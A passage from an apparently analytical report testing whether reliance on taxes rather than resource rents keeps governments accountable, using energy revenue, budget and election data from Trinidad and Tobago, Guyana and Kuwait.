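The long-run averages in this table come from *Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Price Fluctuations in a Small Oil Exporting Economy* (Jagessar and Conrad, 2023), and the 2025 figures come from *Trinidad and Tobago Selected Issues* (Chaverri Morales, Nagle and Matz, 2026). The 2021/22 figure is from the Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago's *Annual Economic Survey 2025* (2026), and the latest budget figure is from the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Government projects $63.4B Budget for 2027* (2026).

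| Period | Energy, % of GDP | % of goods exports | % of state revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s, before the boom | 20 | 75 | 20 |
| 1970s boom | roughly 40 at its peak | roughly 90 | 60 |
| Long-run average | 40 | 80 | 49 |
| 2021/22 | | | 54 |
| 2025 | nearly 20 | about 80 | about 35 |
| 2027 budget | | | 24 |

A second boom, based on gas, began around 1999, when the country started to export liquefied gas. Production peaked in 2010. In the boom's best years, energy probably supplied well over its average share of revenue, which was 49 per cent.

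The oil and gas share of government revenue rose from 25 per cent in 2020/21 to 54 per cent a year later, then fell to 28 per cent in 2023/24. If accountability followed tax reliance from year to year, it should have weakened in 2022, but there was no obvious change in Trinidadian politics. This may be because institutions respond more slowly than gas prices change.

The 24 per cent in the 2027 budget is a forecast, and probably a little low. The Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago lists the taxes and royalties that make up energy revenue, but has no separate line for dividends from the state-owned National Gas Company, so some gas money may be counted as non-energy revenue.

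Trinidad and Tobago raises little from labour taxes. The Ministry of Finance's *Draft Estimates of Revenue for the Financial Year 2026* (2025) put income tax from individuals at TT$6.55 billion, or 12 per cent of the TT$53.7 billion in revenue before borrowing, and VAT at TT$8.2 billion, or 15 per cent. The labour share would be higher if it included national insurance contributions, which go to a separate scheme, but the country clearly fails the labour-tax test.

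The income version is harder to judge. Oil and gas employ only 12,500 people, or 2.2 per cent of workers, and most of GDP comes from other sectors. But much of the other industry developed using gas and electricity that the state sold below market prices. Chaverri Morales and colleagues show that energy-intensive products such as steel and cement rose from about 10 per cent of non-energy goods exports in the early 1970s to 61 per cent in 2010–15. Community, social and personal services, a category that includes most government work, employ 36 per cent of workers. Many people outside the energy sector could lose their livelihoods if the rents stopped.

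### Elections since independence

The People's National Movement (PNM), whose voters are mainly of African descent, governed from 1956 to 1986. Its main rival today is the United National Congress (UNC), whose voters are mainly of Indian descent.

| Election | Energy revenue at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1976, 1981 | Boom | PNM re-elected |
| 1986 | Price collapse | PNM lost, winning 3 of 36 seats |
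| 1991 | Low prices | National Alliance for Reconstruction lost |
| 1995 | Weak recovery | PNM lost office to a UNC-led coalition |
| 2000 | Rising | UNC re-elected |
| 2001 | Falling | 18–18 tie; the president appointed the PNM leader |
| 2002, 2007 | Gas boom | PNM re-elected |
| 2010 | Below the 2008 peak | PNM lost to a UNC-led coalition |
| 2015 | Price fall | UNC-led coalition lost |
| 2020 | Slump | PNM re-elected |
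| 2025 | Falling production | PNM lost |

Seven of these elections changed the government, although in 2001 the president decided who would govern. The latest change came on 28 April 2025, when the UNC won a parliamentary majority. The new prime minister took office three days later. The IMF's *Trinidad and Tobago* (2026) treats the result as routine background to the economy.

Trinidad and Tobago's parliamentary government has faced two armed challenges. In 1970, after oil revenue had begun to weaken, thousands of people joined Black Power marches against unemployment and foreign control of the economy. Part of the army mutinied, and the government declared a state of emergency. The opposition boycotted the 1971 election, so the PNM won every seat. The government then responded to the discontent by buying companies and expanding public employment. Few of the marchers paid enough tax to put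 pressure on the budget, so they won these concessions by threatening public order.

In July 1990, about a hundred members of an Islamist group, the Jamaat al Muslimeen, stormed parliament and held the prime minister hostage for six days. About two dozen people died. The attack followed several years of austerity, and the group's leader presented it as a response to poverty. But the army stayed loyal and few people joined him. Voters removed the government at the next election.

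Recent states of emergency have mostly concerned crime. A PNM government declared one in December 2024, which ended shortly before the party lost the election, and a UNC government declared another in July 2025. Both gave the police wider powers to search and detain people, which weakens the protection courts can offer, though neither prevented an election.

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to score political institutions. It rates Trinidad and Tobago as a broadly stable democracy, with no lasting decline in either boom. Expert scores change slowly and could miss a modest loss of scrutiny of the government.

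### Did citizens pay less in the booms?

In the 1970s the government kept its progressive income tax to avoid depending too much on oil, but adjusted the brackets for inflation so that rising wages would not push people into higher rates. Spending changed more than taxation, with subsidies for petrol, food and utilities reaching about 7 per cent of GDP by 1978. Households still paid tax, but many got back more than before, which would make a tax strike less attractive.

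The government cut income tax during the second boom. From 2006 it charged most people a single rate of 25 per cent and raised the tax-free allowance to TT$60,000 a year. Collier's model predicts such a cut, although governments without oil also cut income taxes in that decade.

When energy revenue fell in 2023/24, other revenue rose from 15 to 20 per cent of GDP. Part of the increase came from the profits of public financial institutions, and the government also paid businesses only about TT$0.7 billion in VAT refunds that year, so the increase does not show that citizens accepted higher taxes. According to the finance minister's speech in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Budget 2027* (2026), the PNM left TT$10.6 billion in unpaid VAT and other tax refunds when it lost office. The speech was partisan, but if the number is right, the state was holding refunds worth more than a fifth of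 a year's revenue without taxpayers' agreement, which is close to the opposite of revenue bargaining.

### Paying for the busts

Incumbents won every election at the height of a boom and lost most of those in a slump. In the mid-1980s the PNM cut subsidies and capital spending, let petrol prices more than quadruple and devalued the currency, and then suffered its worst defeat. Its successor in government, the National Alliance for Reconstruction, cut public pay and introduced VAT in 1990, and kept only two seats in the 1991 election.

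Voters may have been punishing governments for the slump as much as for the austerity, since the two came together. The 2020 election was an exception, because the PNM narrowly won after closing the state oil refinery in 2018 and reducing fuel subsidies. The PNM also kept the 1990 VAT after voters removed the government that had introduced it.

Property tax is a better case for the bargaining argument, because it was too small to matter much to the economy. The PNM passed a new property tax in 2009, and opponents campaigned against it under the slogan "Axe the Tax". The PNM called an election in 2010, more than two years early, and lost, partly because of anger over corruption in public construction. This is also the clearest evidence against the revenue version, because the government left office after losing even though energy still supplied roughly half of revenue.

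The coalition that won suspended the tax, and a later PNM government revived it. In 2024 it raised TT$99 million, about 0.2 per cent of revenue. The UNC promised to abolish it and won in 2025, and the new government's estimates for 2026 show no receipts from it. VAT raised almost a hundred times as much in 2024 without provoking a comparable campaign. That contrast fits Collier's model and suggests that the scrutiny a tax provokes depends more on whether people see the bill than on its size. Homeowners used their influence to get rid of the tax but gained no new power over how the government spends energy revenue.

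The UNC has since sought revenue from less conspicuous taxes. Its 2026 estimates included TT$530 million from a surcharge on landlords and a tax on commercial assets, more than five times what the property tax had raised. The estimates also roughly tripled expected revenue from duties on beer and spirits. A year later the government cut taxes on locally produced alcohol, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Mixed Budget bag from Tancoo* (2026).

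Since 2008, governments have mostly put off choosing between raising taxes and cutting spending. From 1990 to 2008, spending rose almost exactly in step with oil prices. When revenue later weakened, spending did not fall with it, and by 2025 it was nearly 4 per cent of GDP above its 2008 level. Chaverri Morales and colleagues report that central government debt rose from 27 per cent of GDP in 2005 to 68 per cent at the end of 2025. The defeats of incumbent governments in the 1986 and 1991 elections give politicians good reason to borrow before they raise taxes or cut spending.

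### Parliament, unions and two ethnic blocs

As in Norway and Botswana, democratic institutions in Trinidad came before the windfall. Trinidadians had universal suffrage from 1946 and party government from 1956, well before oil revenue surged in 1974. A comparison with Mauritius strengthens this explanation. *Natural Resources and Small Island Economies* describes the two countries in the early 1960s as very similar, both British colonies with parliaments, sugar plantations and ethnically mixed populations of 800,000 to 900,000. Mauritius had no oil, and both countries remained democracies. Whatever preserved elections in Mauritius could plausibly have preserved them in Trinidad too, without any contribution from the tax system, though other causes are easy to miss when comparing only two countries.

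Both countries are small, which might make their rulers easier to watch. But small size is not enough to make a government accountable, because Equatorial Guinea has a similar population to Trinidad and Tobago and its government did not become accountable.

Unions probably mattered more. About 70 per cent of workers belonged to one in the early 1970s. Oil workers, who had had a union since 1937, were less than 4 per cent of the labour force, but a strike by them could interrupt the state's main source of foreign currency. In the mid-1970s oil and sugar unions helped found the United Labour Front, which became the official opposition in 1976 and from which the UNC later grew. The unions' leverage came from their members' work rather than from taxes. It also led the state to buy failing firms to save jobs and to grant pay rises that it could not afford once prices fell.

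Ethnic party competition gives each side a large and loyal base. In 1970 people of African descent made up 43 per cent of the population and people of Indian descent 40 per cent, so neither community could expect to govern forever by numbers alone, and a defeated party could survive in opposition. However, the same balance existed during the PNM's thirty years in power, when the opposition was divided, which weakens this explanation. Guyana has a similar party system and went through two decades of rigged elections before it had oil. Having two strong blocs does not ensure honest elections, though it seems to help once elections are honest. Loyal voters also overlook many of their party's failures, so voters punish a government mainly in the few marginal constituencies.

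### Jobs, contracts and corruption

Trinidad and Tobago looks less successful if accountability means more than being able to change the government. Energy money has paid for patronage under every party. During the 1970s boom, the number of public employees grew from 86,000 to 158,000, more than a third of all workers. A public works programme hired about 50,000 people during 1980, typically for two hours' work a day. Its successors became known for partisan hiring, and some contracts went to gang leaders.

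Many workers have reason to vote for whichever party will keep paying them. The change of government in 2025 shows how much their jobs and pay can depend on who wins. Within months, the new administration suspended two of the main work programmes, CEPEP and the Unemployment Relief Programme. Employment in community, social and personal services in the first nine months of 2025 was 10,600 lower than a year earlier, according to the Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago. The programmes had a poor reputation, so suspending them may have been sensible. But the same government then gave public servants a 10 per cent pay rise, and the finance minister told parliament that "when UNC wins, public servants win" (Caribbean National Weekly's *Trinidad government announces $59.2 billion budget for 2026 fiscal year*).

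Citizens can at least see more of the resource money than citizens in Botswana can. The law on the country's savings fund, the Heritage and Stabilisation Fund, requires regular reports and audited accounts, and newspapers ask about the resource money outside the fund. Four days before the October 2026 budget, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Will Mr Tancoo hide T&T's energy windfall?* (2026) pressed the finance minister to account for the extra revenue of the previous three months.

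Courts have rarely punished corruption after it was exposed. The best-known case concerns contracts for a new terminal at Piarco airport, which a UNC government built in the late 1990s. Prosecutors first charged former ministers and businessmen in the early 2000s. In 2023, a jury in Florida found that several of the defendants owed the state damages, but the criminal cases in Trinidad had still not produced a conviction. Transparency International's index of perceived public corruption, on which lower scores mean more perceived corruption, has recently given the country about 40 points out of 100, well below Botswana and Chile.

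## Guyana: oil growth faster than any tax system could match

Guyana began producing oil in December 2019, when it was a poor country that already held elections and funded its government mainly through taxes. A consortium led by ExxonMobil now pumps about 900,000 barrels a day from the offshore Stabroek Block, roughly one per inhabitant. By 2025 the economy was more than six times as large as in 2019.

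Most of the figures in this table come from the finance minister's *Budget Speech 2026* (Singh, 2026). The 2022 withdrawal is derived from the running total in Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B* (2026). NCB Capital Markets' *Guyana’s Oil Revenues to Fund 32.0% of 2026 Budget as Spending Expands* gives the budget shares for 2022, 2024 and 2026. The oil fund's official name is the Natural Resource Fund.

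| Year | Real GDP (2019 = 100) | Real non-oil GDP (2019 = 100) | Oil, % of GDP at 2012 prices | Withdrawn from the oil fund, US$ million | Withdrawal, % of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 143 | 93 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 172 | 97 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 281 | 108 | 62 | 608 | 23 |
| 2023 | 376 | 121 | 68 | 1,002 | 27 |
| 2024 | 541 | 138 | 75 | 1,586 | 29 |
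| 2025 | 646 | 158 | 76 | 2,463 | 37 |
| 2026 budget | | | | 2,374 | 32 |

The oil shares in the table are too high for recent years because they value oil at 2012 prices, which were above US$100 a barrel, compared with an average of US$69 in 2025. Guyana Chronicle's *Gov’t welcomes IMF’s favourable assessment of Guyana’s economic policies, performance* gives the budget deficit as a share of both total and non-oil GDP. The ratio of the two implies that oil accounted for about 56 per cent of GDP in 2022 and 65 per cent in 2024.

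The budget shares understate the state's dependence on oil, because borrowing pays for much of the budget. Withdrawals from the fund rose from 42 per cent of revenue in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2025, and the 2026 budget put them at 46 per cent. Taxes supplied only 44 per cent of revenue in 2025, so three years after Guyana first spent oil money, it no longer passed the test for the revenue version of the taxed-economy thesis.

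### How much of the oil money reaches Guyana

Under the 2016 contract for the Stabroek Block, the companies can use up to 75 per cent of the oil to recover their costs, according to News Room's *Billions earned from profit oil, royalties in first half of 2025* (2025). They split the rest, called profit oil, equally with the government, which also receives a 2 per cent royalty. If the companies claim the full 75 per cent, the government gets 14.5 per cent of the oil's value, 12.5 from profit oil and 2 from the royalty. In 2025 the government received US$2.46 billion from profit oil and royalties, 13.8 per cent of the value of crude exports.

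GDP counts all of that oil as Guyanese output. Gross national product, which leaves out income earned by foreigners, was US$22.2 billion in 2025, compared with a GDP of US$25.5 billion. Even GNP overstates what Guyanese people receive, because the companies also take money out of the country to recover their earlier investments, and that counts as a movement of capital, not income. Net foreign direct investment was minus US$3.5 billion in 2025, although foreign companies were still developing new oil fields. The World Bank expects it to stay negative because the companies are taking oil proceeds home.

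A rough alternative to GDP is the non-oil economy plus the government's oil receipts. In 2024 this came to about US$10.7 billion, less than half of GDP. That is under US$12,000 per person, compared with GDP per person of US$25,550. By this measure, the non-oil economy supplied three-quarters of what Guyanese people and their government received.

That seems to support the income version of the thesis, but much of the non-oil economy now relies on government spending. Construction accounted for 30 per cent of non-oil growth between 2019 and 2025, and the government was paying for roads, bridges, hospitals and housing. Its capital spending in 2024 equalled almost two-fifths of non-oil GDP, though part of it went on imports.

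### Tax cuts and cash grants

Since 2020 the government has cut the taxes that people notice most. In 2020 workers paid income tax on monthly earnings above 65,000 Guyanese dollars (G$), about US$310. That threshold had doubled to G$130,000 by 2025 and rose to G$140,000 in 2026. If it had only kept pace with consumer prices, which rose 22 per cent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, it would have been about G$79,000. The increases up to 2025 freed about 60,000 people from income tax and the 2026 increase freed another 5,000, according to government figures reported in Guyana Times' *Budget 2026*. The lowest-paid public employees owed a little income tax in 2021 but none by 2025.

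In 2025 the government also lowered the two rates of income tax, from 28 and 40 per cent to 25 and 35 per cent. Its 2026 budget abolished the property tax on individuals and company tax on farming and food processing, according to Our Today. The state gives up more revenue through remissions, which excuse particular importers and investors from taxes and duties. The Ministry of Finance's *Mid Year Report 2024* (2024) reports them in a separate table. Remissions may weaken taxpayers' bargaining with the state more than a general tax cut of the same size would, because a firm that wants a remission has reason to please officials and little reason to join other taxpayers in making demands.

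Revenue from less conspicuous taxes grew in 2025. VAT and excise revenue rose 15.5 per cent, and customs and trade taxes rose 27 per cent, mainly because Guyanese were buying more imported goods. As in Trinidad and Tobago, this pattern fits Collier's model.

Guyana fails the labour-tax test even more clearly than Trinidad and Tobago, because labour taxes now supply very little of its revenue. Income taxes of all kinds brought in G$145.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kaieteur News' *GRA raked in $160.5B in taxes during first half of 2026* (2026). Private companies paid G$67.4 billion of that, and withholding taxes, which came partly from firms in the oil industry, raised another G$37.1 billion. That leaves at most G$41 billion from taxes on wages, or 8 per cent of central government revenue.

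The state has started to pay citizens directly. It gave every adult a grant of G$100,000, about US$480, and distribution continued through 2025. Parents of a newborn get the same amount, and each schoolchild gets G$50,000 a year plus G$5,000 for a uniform. A couple with two schoolchildren could therefore receive G$310,000 in the year the adult grant arrived. The government's transfers in 2025, not all of them to households, totaled G$265.5 billion, more than twice what it raised from personal income tax and withholding taxes combined.

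### Does the state still need taxes?

The government still needs taxes, but so far it has mostly chosen to collect less relative to the size of the non-oil economy. In 2025 it ran a deficit of G$309 billion even after withdrawing nearly all of that year's oil receipts, and the deficit would have more than doubled without its G$435 billion in taxes. Tax revenue rose by only 3.6 per cent that year, while the non-oil economy grew by 14 per cent after inflation.

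The government cut taxes even though the old system still worked. In 2024 it collected about a quarter of non-oil GDP in tax, much closer to Norway's share than to Equatorial Guinea's. But no plausible tax reform could have kept up with oil revenue. To replace the 2024 withdrawal from the oil fund, Guyana would have had to raise taxes from 25 to 44 per cent of non-oil GDP, and the withdrawal grew by 55 per cent the following year.

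The need for taxes is about to fall sharply. Higher oil prices in 2026 helped the companies recover their past costs sooner than expected and left more profit oil to share. The government now expects to receive 84 of the year's 326 cargoes as profit oil, up from an earlier forecast of 40 of 309, according to Kaieteur News' *Guyana’s 2026 oil earnings forecast jumps from US$2.8B to US$6.5B* (2026).

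Under the fund's rules, the government's withdrawal limit each year depends on the previous year's receipts. It can withdraw all of the first US$1 billion, 95 per cent of the second, 90 per cent of the third, 85 per cent of the fourth, 50 per cent of the fifth and 10 per cent of anything above that. Receipts of US$6.5 billion in 2026 would let it withdraw about US$4.35 billion in 2027. That would be nearly US$2 billion more than in 2026, an increase equal to 85 per cent of all the taxes in the 2026 budget.

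Most of this money has already arrived. The fund took in US$3.88 billion from January to September (The Rio Times, *Guyana Oil Earnings Reach US$3.88 Billion*, 2026) and a record US$1.26 billion in October (The Rio Times, *Guyana Oil Fund Takes Record US$1.26B Month*, 2026). Those receipts alone would cover a withdrawal of US$4.2 billion.

If the state's other revenue stayed at its 2026 level, the fund would supply about 61 per cent of its total revenue in 2027. The government might use the money to borrow less, build more or cut taxes further. Norway saved almost all of its windfall from the same rise in prices, whereas Guyana's rules hold back two-thirds of the money for only a year.

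The rules have been easy to change. A 2024 amendment raised that year's withdrawal ceiling from about US$1.15 billion to US$1.59 billion, when the governing party had a one-seat majority in the National Assembly. The Assembly has to approve withdrawals, as Norway's parliament does, but this limits a government only when its own members are willing to refuse approval.

### The disputed count of 2020

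Guyana's most serious recent threat to elections came before it had spent any oil money. In December 2018, David Granger's coalition government lost a confidence vote by one vote. It challenged the result in court and did not hold the election until March 2020. The official in charge of the count in the largest district, which includes the capital, then announced figures that gave Granger's coalition victory but did not match the results from individual polling stations. Foreign observers rejected the figures.

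A national recount, watched by a team from the Caribbean Community, showed that the opposition People's Progressive Party/Civic (PPP/C) had won by about 15,000 votes. The chief election officer tried to leave out more than 115,000 ballots, enough to reverse the outcome. In July the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's highest court of appeal, ruled that the recount had to stand. The United States restricted visas for people it accused of undermining the election. Irfaan Ali of the PPP/C took office as president in August, five months after the vote.

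Officials tried to keep a defeated government in power in 2020, even though taxes still paid for most of the state. Judges, foreign governments and party agents with copies of the polling-station results stopped the attempt without relying on taxpayers' ability to withhold money. Oil may still have made the dispute worse, because the winner would control the coming revenue.

Outside pressure might be less effective against a richer Guyana. But Venezuela claims about two-thirds of the country's territory, so any Guyanese government has a strong reason to keep American support.

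### The election of September 2025

The 2025 election was the first in which a Guyanese government could campaign on several years of oil spending. The PPP/C won about 55 per cent of the vote and 36 of the 65 seats, up from 33 in 2020. Singh called the result a landslide and attributed it to the government's record and manifesto.

Observers from the European Union and the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, found that voting was peaceful and well run. But they reported that the governing party had benefited from state resources during the campaign, and that official events were hard to tell apart from party campaigning. The EU mission also found that state media favoured the government. Cash grants and new roads are legitimate policies, but it is hard for an opposition party to compete with them when the government can deliver them shortly before a vote.

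The PPP/C's gain in votes was less dramatic than its gain in seats. It received about 242,000 votes, only about 9,000 more than in 2020, even though every adult had become eligible for a grant and the economy had more than quadrupled. Its lead grew mainly because its opponents split and received fewer votes in total. Oil spending may have discouraged opposition supporters from voting, but a weak and divided opposition could have produced the same result without oil.

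The main opposition party is now We Invest in Nationhood (WIN), which the businessman Azruddin Mohamed founded a few months before the election. It won 16 seats and pushed A Partnership for National Unity, the core of Granger's old coalition, into third place with 12. The new party's success suggests that many voters were willing to leave their traditional side, in a country where ethnic loyalty has long decided elections.

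Mohamed's legal position makes it hard to judge how freely WIN can oppose the government. The United States sanctioned him in 2024 over alleged gold smuggling, and several Guyanese banks closed the accounts of WIN candidates before the election. American prosecutors charged him with fraud and money laundering in October 2025, and Guyana began extradition proceedings. He denies wrongdoing and calls the case political. Opposition members could not elect him their leader in the National Assembly until January 2026, almost five months after the election. Because the charges are American, they are not evidence that the PPP/C invented a case, but the government has benefited from its main rival's troubles.

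### Scrutiny during the 2026 windfall

Higher oil prices gave the government more room to spend in 2026. In July the Assembly passed a supplementary budget of US$263 million (Rojas 2026, *Guyana Gold Record Pace Fuels US$263M Budget Push*). The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports that the Inter-American Development Bank lists a new universal cash grant of US$500, continued electricity subsidies and a zero tax rate on fuel among the measures protecting households from the oil shock.

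Guyanese citizens can find out how much oil money comes in. The government publishes receipts in the official gazette, and the central bank reports on the oil fund every month. Botswana's citizens never had such regular information about diamonds. How Guyana's government uses the money is more contentious. The Kaieteur News editorial *Oil dollars* (2026) complained that nobody had accounted for the billions withdrawn, and Aubrey Norton, who leads the largest party in A Partnership for National Unity, called for more oversight of the fund.

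Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo replies that withdrawals go into the same account as other revenue, so nobody can trace oil dollars to a particular project. He is right, and a list of "oil-funded" hospitals would reveal little, because the government could spend the tax revenue this freed up on something else. Citizens would learn more from knowing whether contracts were competitive, whether the state overpaid and whether the finished roads were well built.

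The companies' costs deserve at least as much scrutiny. If auditors reject US$100 million of claimed costs, the oil that would have covered them becomes profit oil and Guyana gains US$50 million. In July 2026 the IMF urged the government to settle its long-running disputes with ExxonMobil over these audits, through arbitration if necessary, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *IMF urges Guyana to resolve Exxon cost-oil disputes, strengthen oversight* (2026). In October it was still pressing for this and for tighter oversight of public spending, according to Kaieteur News' *IMF urges Govt. to tighten oversight of oil spending, resolve outstanding audits* (2026). A government that had to raise the missing money from voters might have moved faster, though ExxonMobil is also hard for a small state to confront.

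### Entrenchment or competition?

People who think oil is entrenching the PPP/C can point to the grants, the construction contracts, the observers' criticism and the party's larger majority. The party will also have far more to spend before the next general election, due by 2030. In January, before the price rise, the government expected to withdraw US$4.3 billion in 2029. Many voters and firms may conclude that they would lose too much by opposing the PPP/C.

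The party's small gain in votes, WIN's sudden rise and a press that attacks the government almost daily support the view that competition remains real. Ali came to power by defeating an incumbent who had the support of senior election officials. Guyana also had rigged elections long before it had oil, so not every abuse of power there has to come from oil money.

The 2025 result fits both views. Incumbents in Trinidad and Tobago won every election at the height of a boom but lost office later, so the PPP/C's victory during the fastest growth in the world is weak evidence about whether it could lose. Guyana has spent oil money only since 2022 and has held one general election in that time, while studies of many countries find that effects on democracy can take years to appear. The country has also not yet had to make large cuts after a long fall in prices.

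Taxes as a share of non-oil GDP would be a useful early indicator. A steady fall from about a quarter would show that the government was giving up taxes even as people became better able to pay them. Further changes to the withdrawal rules would show how much the legal limit constrains the government. Political indicators include whether local elections take place on time, courts rule against ministers in important cases, opposition parties can keep bank accounts and get time on state television, and opposition supporters still get public jobs and contracts. The strongest evidence would come from an election held after several years of low oil prices, when the government had cut grants or raised taxes, and from whether the PPP/C, if it lost, left office without another five-month dispute.

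## Kuwait, Timor-Leste and Nauru: elected bodies where rents paid for almost everything

In Kuwait, Timor-Leste and Nauru, citizens elected legislatures but funded very little of their governments' spending. By contrast, Botswana raised about half its revenue from sources other than diamonds even at the height of its diamond boom, and taxes bring in 44 per cent of Guyana's revenue. If states stay accountable only when taxpayers provide most of their money, the elected bodies in Kuwait, Timor-Leste and Nauru should have been weak or short-lived.

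| | Kuwait | Timor-Leste | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 5 million | About 1.4 million | About 12,000 |
| Rents, including income from invested rents | 88–94% of revenue in recent years | Roughly 80–90% of state spending in most years since 2008 | Nearly all revenue in the 1970s and 1980s |
| Tax on wages | None, apart from social contributions | 10% of monthly pay above US$500 | None until 2014 |
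| Elected members' strongest power | Forcing out ministers | Choosing and removing the government | Choosing and removing the president |

### What Kuwait's deputies could do

Kuwaitis elected 50 members to their first National Assembly in January 1963. The emir appoints the prime minister, who has always come from the ruling al-Sabah family, so winning an election has never put anyone in charge of the government. Cabinet ministers also sit in the Assembly and can vote on most bills.

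Any deputy could question a minister in the chamber, and ten deputies could then call for a vote of confidence. Ministers could not vote, and a simple majority of the elected members could remove the minister. According to Herb (2016), in *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*, no minister had ever lost such a vote, but several had resigned because they expected to lose. Bahrain requires a two-thirds majority to remove a minister this way, and the other Gulf monarchies do not allow it. Kuwait's deputies could also declare that they were unable to work with the prime minister, and the emir then had to replace him or call an election.

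Kuwait's Assembly had power over government borrowing. The government's authority to issue debt lapsed in 2017, and deputies would not renew it. By 2020 ministers were warning that they might soon be unable to pay salaries, and the government covered the shortfall by selling assets from one state fund to another. The ruler therefore came under financial pressure despite enormous savings, even though nobody had withheld any tax. The government enacted a new debt law in March 2025, ten months after the emir closed the Assembly, and issued bonds worth almost 12 per cent of GDP that year, according to the IMF.

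Deputies had much less control over the savings themselves. The Kuwait Investment Authority's assets were worth an estimated 640 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025. A 1982 law forbids officials to disclose information about them to the public, so the authority briefed the Assembly behind closed doors.

Deputies used their powers mostly to press the government to spend more. They demanded higher public salaries and relief for household debts, and they resisted VAT. This suited their voters, since most employed Kuwaitis work for the state. Energy subsidies alone cost about 7 per cent of GDP in 2024, nearly six times what the government collected in taxes and fees.

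The spending has continued without the Assembly. In the financial year ending March 2026, salaries and subsidies took 81.5 per cent of the 23.6 billion dinar budget, according to the finance ministry's accounts in Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026). Oil supplied 83 per cent of the 16.45 billion dinars in revenue, which excludes the investment authority's income. Taxes and fees probably supplied less than 4 per cent.

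### Three closures

The al-Sabah turned against the Assembly within a few years. In 1967 the interior ministry rigged the election in at least one district, which kept most of the opposition out. The 1971 election was reasonably fair, but the ruling family shut the Assembly in 1976. It allowed elections again in 1981, hoping that the new deputies would agree to weaken the constitution, but they did not. In 1985 the opposition won a majority for the first time, forced out one minister and began questioning others. The emir closed the Assembly in 1986 and in 1990 replaced it with a council that had few powers.

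Iraq invaded a few months later. In October 1990 leading Kuwaitis met the exiled ruling family in Jeddah and offered support in return for a promise to restore the constitution. The United States also pressed the emir, and Kuwaitis elected a new Assembly in October 1992. It worked fairly steadily for a decade. But Kuwait held ten elections in the 18 years from 2006, and only the Assembly of 2016–20 lasted a full term, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*.

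The latest conflict began when 48 of the 50 elected members backed an amnesty bill to restore the political rights of former deputies convicted of storming parliament in 2011 (Verfassungsblog 2024). The cabinet sent the bill back. In February 2024 the Assembly voted to keep a deputy's remark about the emir's speech in the record, and Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved the Assembly. In April voters again elected an Assembly with a strong opposition.

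On 10 May the emir dissolved the new Assembly too, before it had met. He also suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. These include the requirement to hold an election within two months of a dissolution and, as Al-Majed notes in *Kuwait needs political stability to implement reforms*, the article that forbids suspending the constitution. The emir and his cabinet now make laws by decree. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) points out that this left no clear way to bring the Assembly back.

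Kuwait's parliament had not come back by the autumn of 2026. In August the government stripped naturalised Kuwaitis of the right to vote and stand for election, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). On 5 September the country's highest court gave prison sentences to five former deputies (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026). One was Musallam al-Barrak, who used to win more votes than any other Kuwaiti politician and is now abroad. The court convicted another twelve former deputies without sentencing them. Some of the defendants had used social media to criticise compulsory fingerprinting.

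Kuwaitis paid almost no tax whether the Assembly was open or closed, so changes in tax reliance cannot explain when it closed. The lack of taxes may still have made closure easier. When King Charles I ruled England without a Parliament from 1629 to 1640, he had to do without the taxes that only Parliament could grant, whereas the emir's oil revenue did not depend on the Assembly. Kuwaitis could protest, and in 2011 a prime minister resigned after large demonstrations. But most Kuwaitis draw a state salary, and since 2024 the government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. People who lose their citizenship can also lose their jobs and benefits.

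Contrary to the bargaining argument, Kuwait's government has also found it easier to raise revenue since it closed the elected body, which had obstructed taxes. It has increased fees for public services, and in 2025 it began to charge large multinational companies a 15 per cent tax. The IMF wants it to extend company tax to all domestic firms and to introduce VAT.

### Why Kuwait and not the United Arab Emirates?

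Like Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) lived on oil, taxed its citizens very lightly, and had ruling families that had once relied on British protection. But its Federal National Council can only advise. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its members and choose who may vote for the other half. In *The Wages of Oil*, Herb (2014) compares the two countries to find out why only Kuwait acquired a strong parliament.

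Herb rejects an explanation close to the taxed-economy thesis. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on contributions from merchants, and the political scientist Jill Crystal argued that the merchants' strength explains Kuwait's more open politics. But other Gulf towns also had powerful merchants. Over comparable periods in the first decade of the twentieth century, steamships called at Manama in Bahrain 65 times, at Dubai 50 times and at Kuwait 34 times. Merchants in all three places demanded legislative councils in 1938, but neither Bahrain nor Dubai has a strong parliament today.

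Kuwait's merchants had also lost much of their influence long before 1962. Mubarak al-Sabah, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, built a customs house. Once he could tax goods as they arrived, he no longer had to ask merchants for donations, and he ruled more absolutely than his predecessors. The merchants' contributions had given them influence only while they were free to refuse them. This fits the bargaining model, but not the expectation that more taxation brings more accountability. In 1938 merchants still managed to force a later ruler to accept a legislative council, with the support of most of the ruling family and, at first, the British agent. The British withdrew their support when the council tried to take control of the oil revenue. The ruler shut it in 1939 and gave most government posts to his relatives.

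Herb attributes Kuwait's elected parliament to the threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent on 19 June 1961, and within a week Iraq's prime minister claimed the whole country. The Soviet Union then blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. Kuwait could not defend itself, and its enemies described it as a family sitting on an oil field. An elected parliament made it look more like a nation and made it easier for Britain and Egypt to defend. On 26 August the emir, Abdullah Salim, began preparing elections for a constitutional convention. The UAE never faced a comparable danger, because Iran disputed three islands with it but did not claim the mainland.

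Abdullah Salim's views also mattered. When his son tried to raise the threshold for removing a minister to two-thirds, the emir sided with the drafters who wanted a simple majority. But he had ruled since 1950 and had done little to share power until Iraq threatened him.

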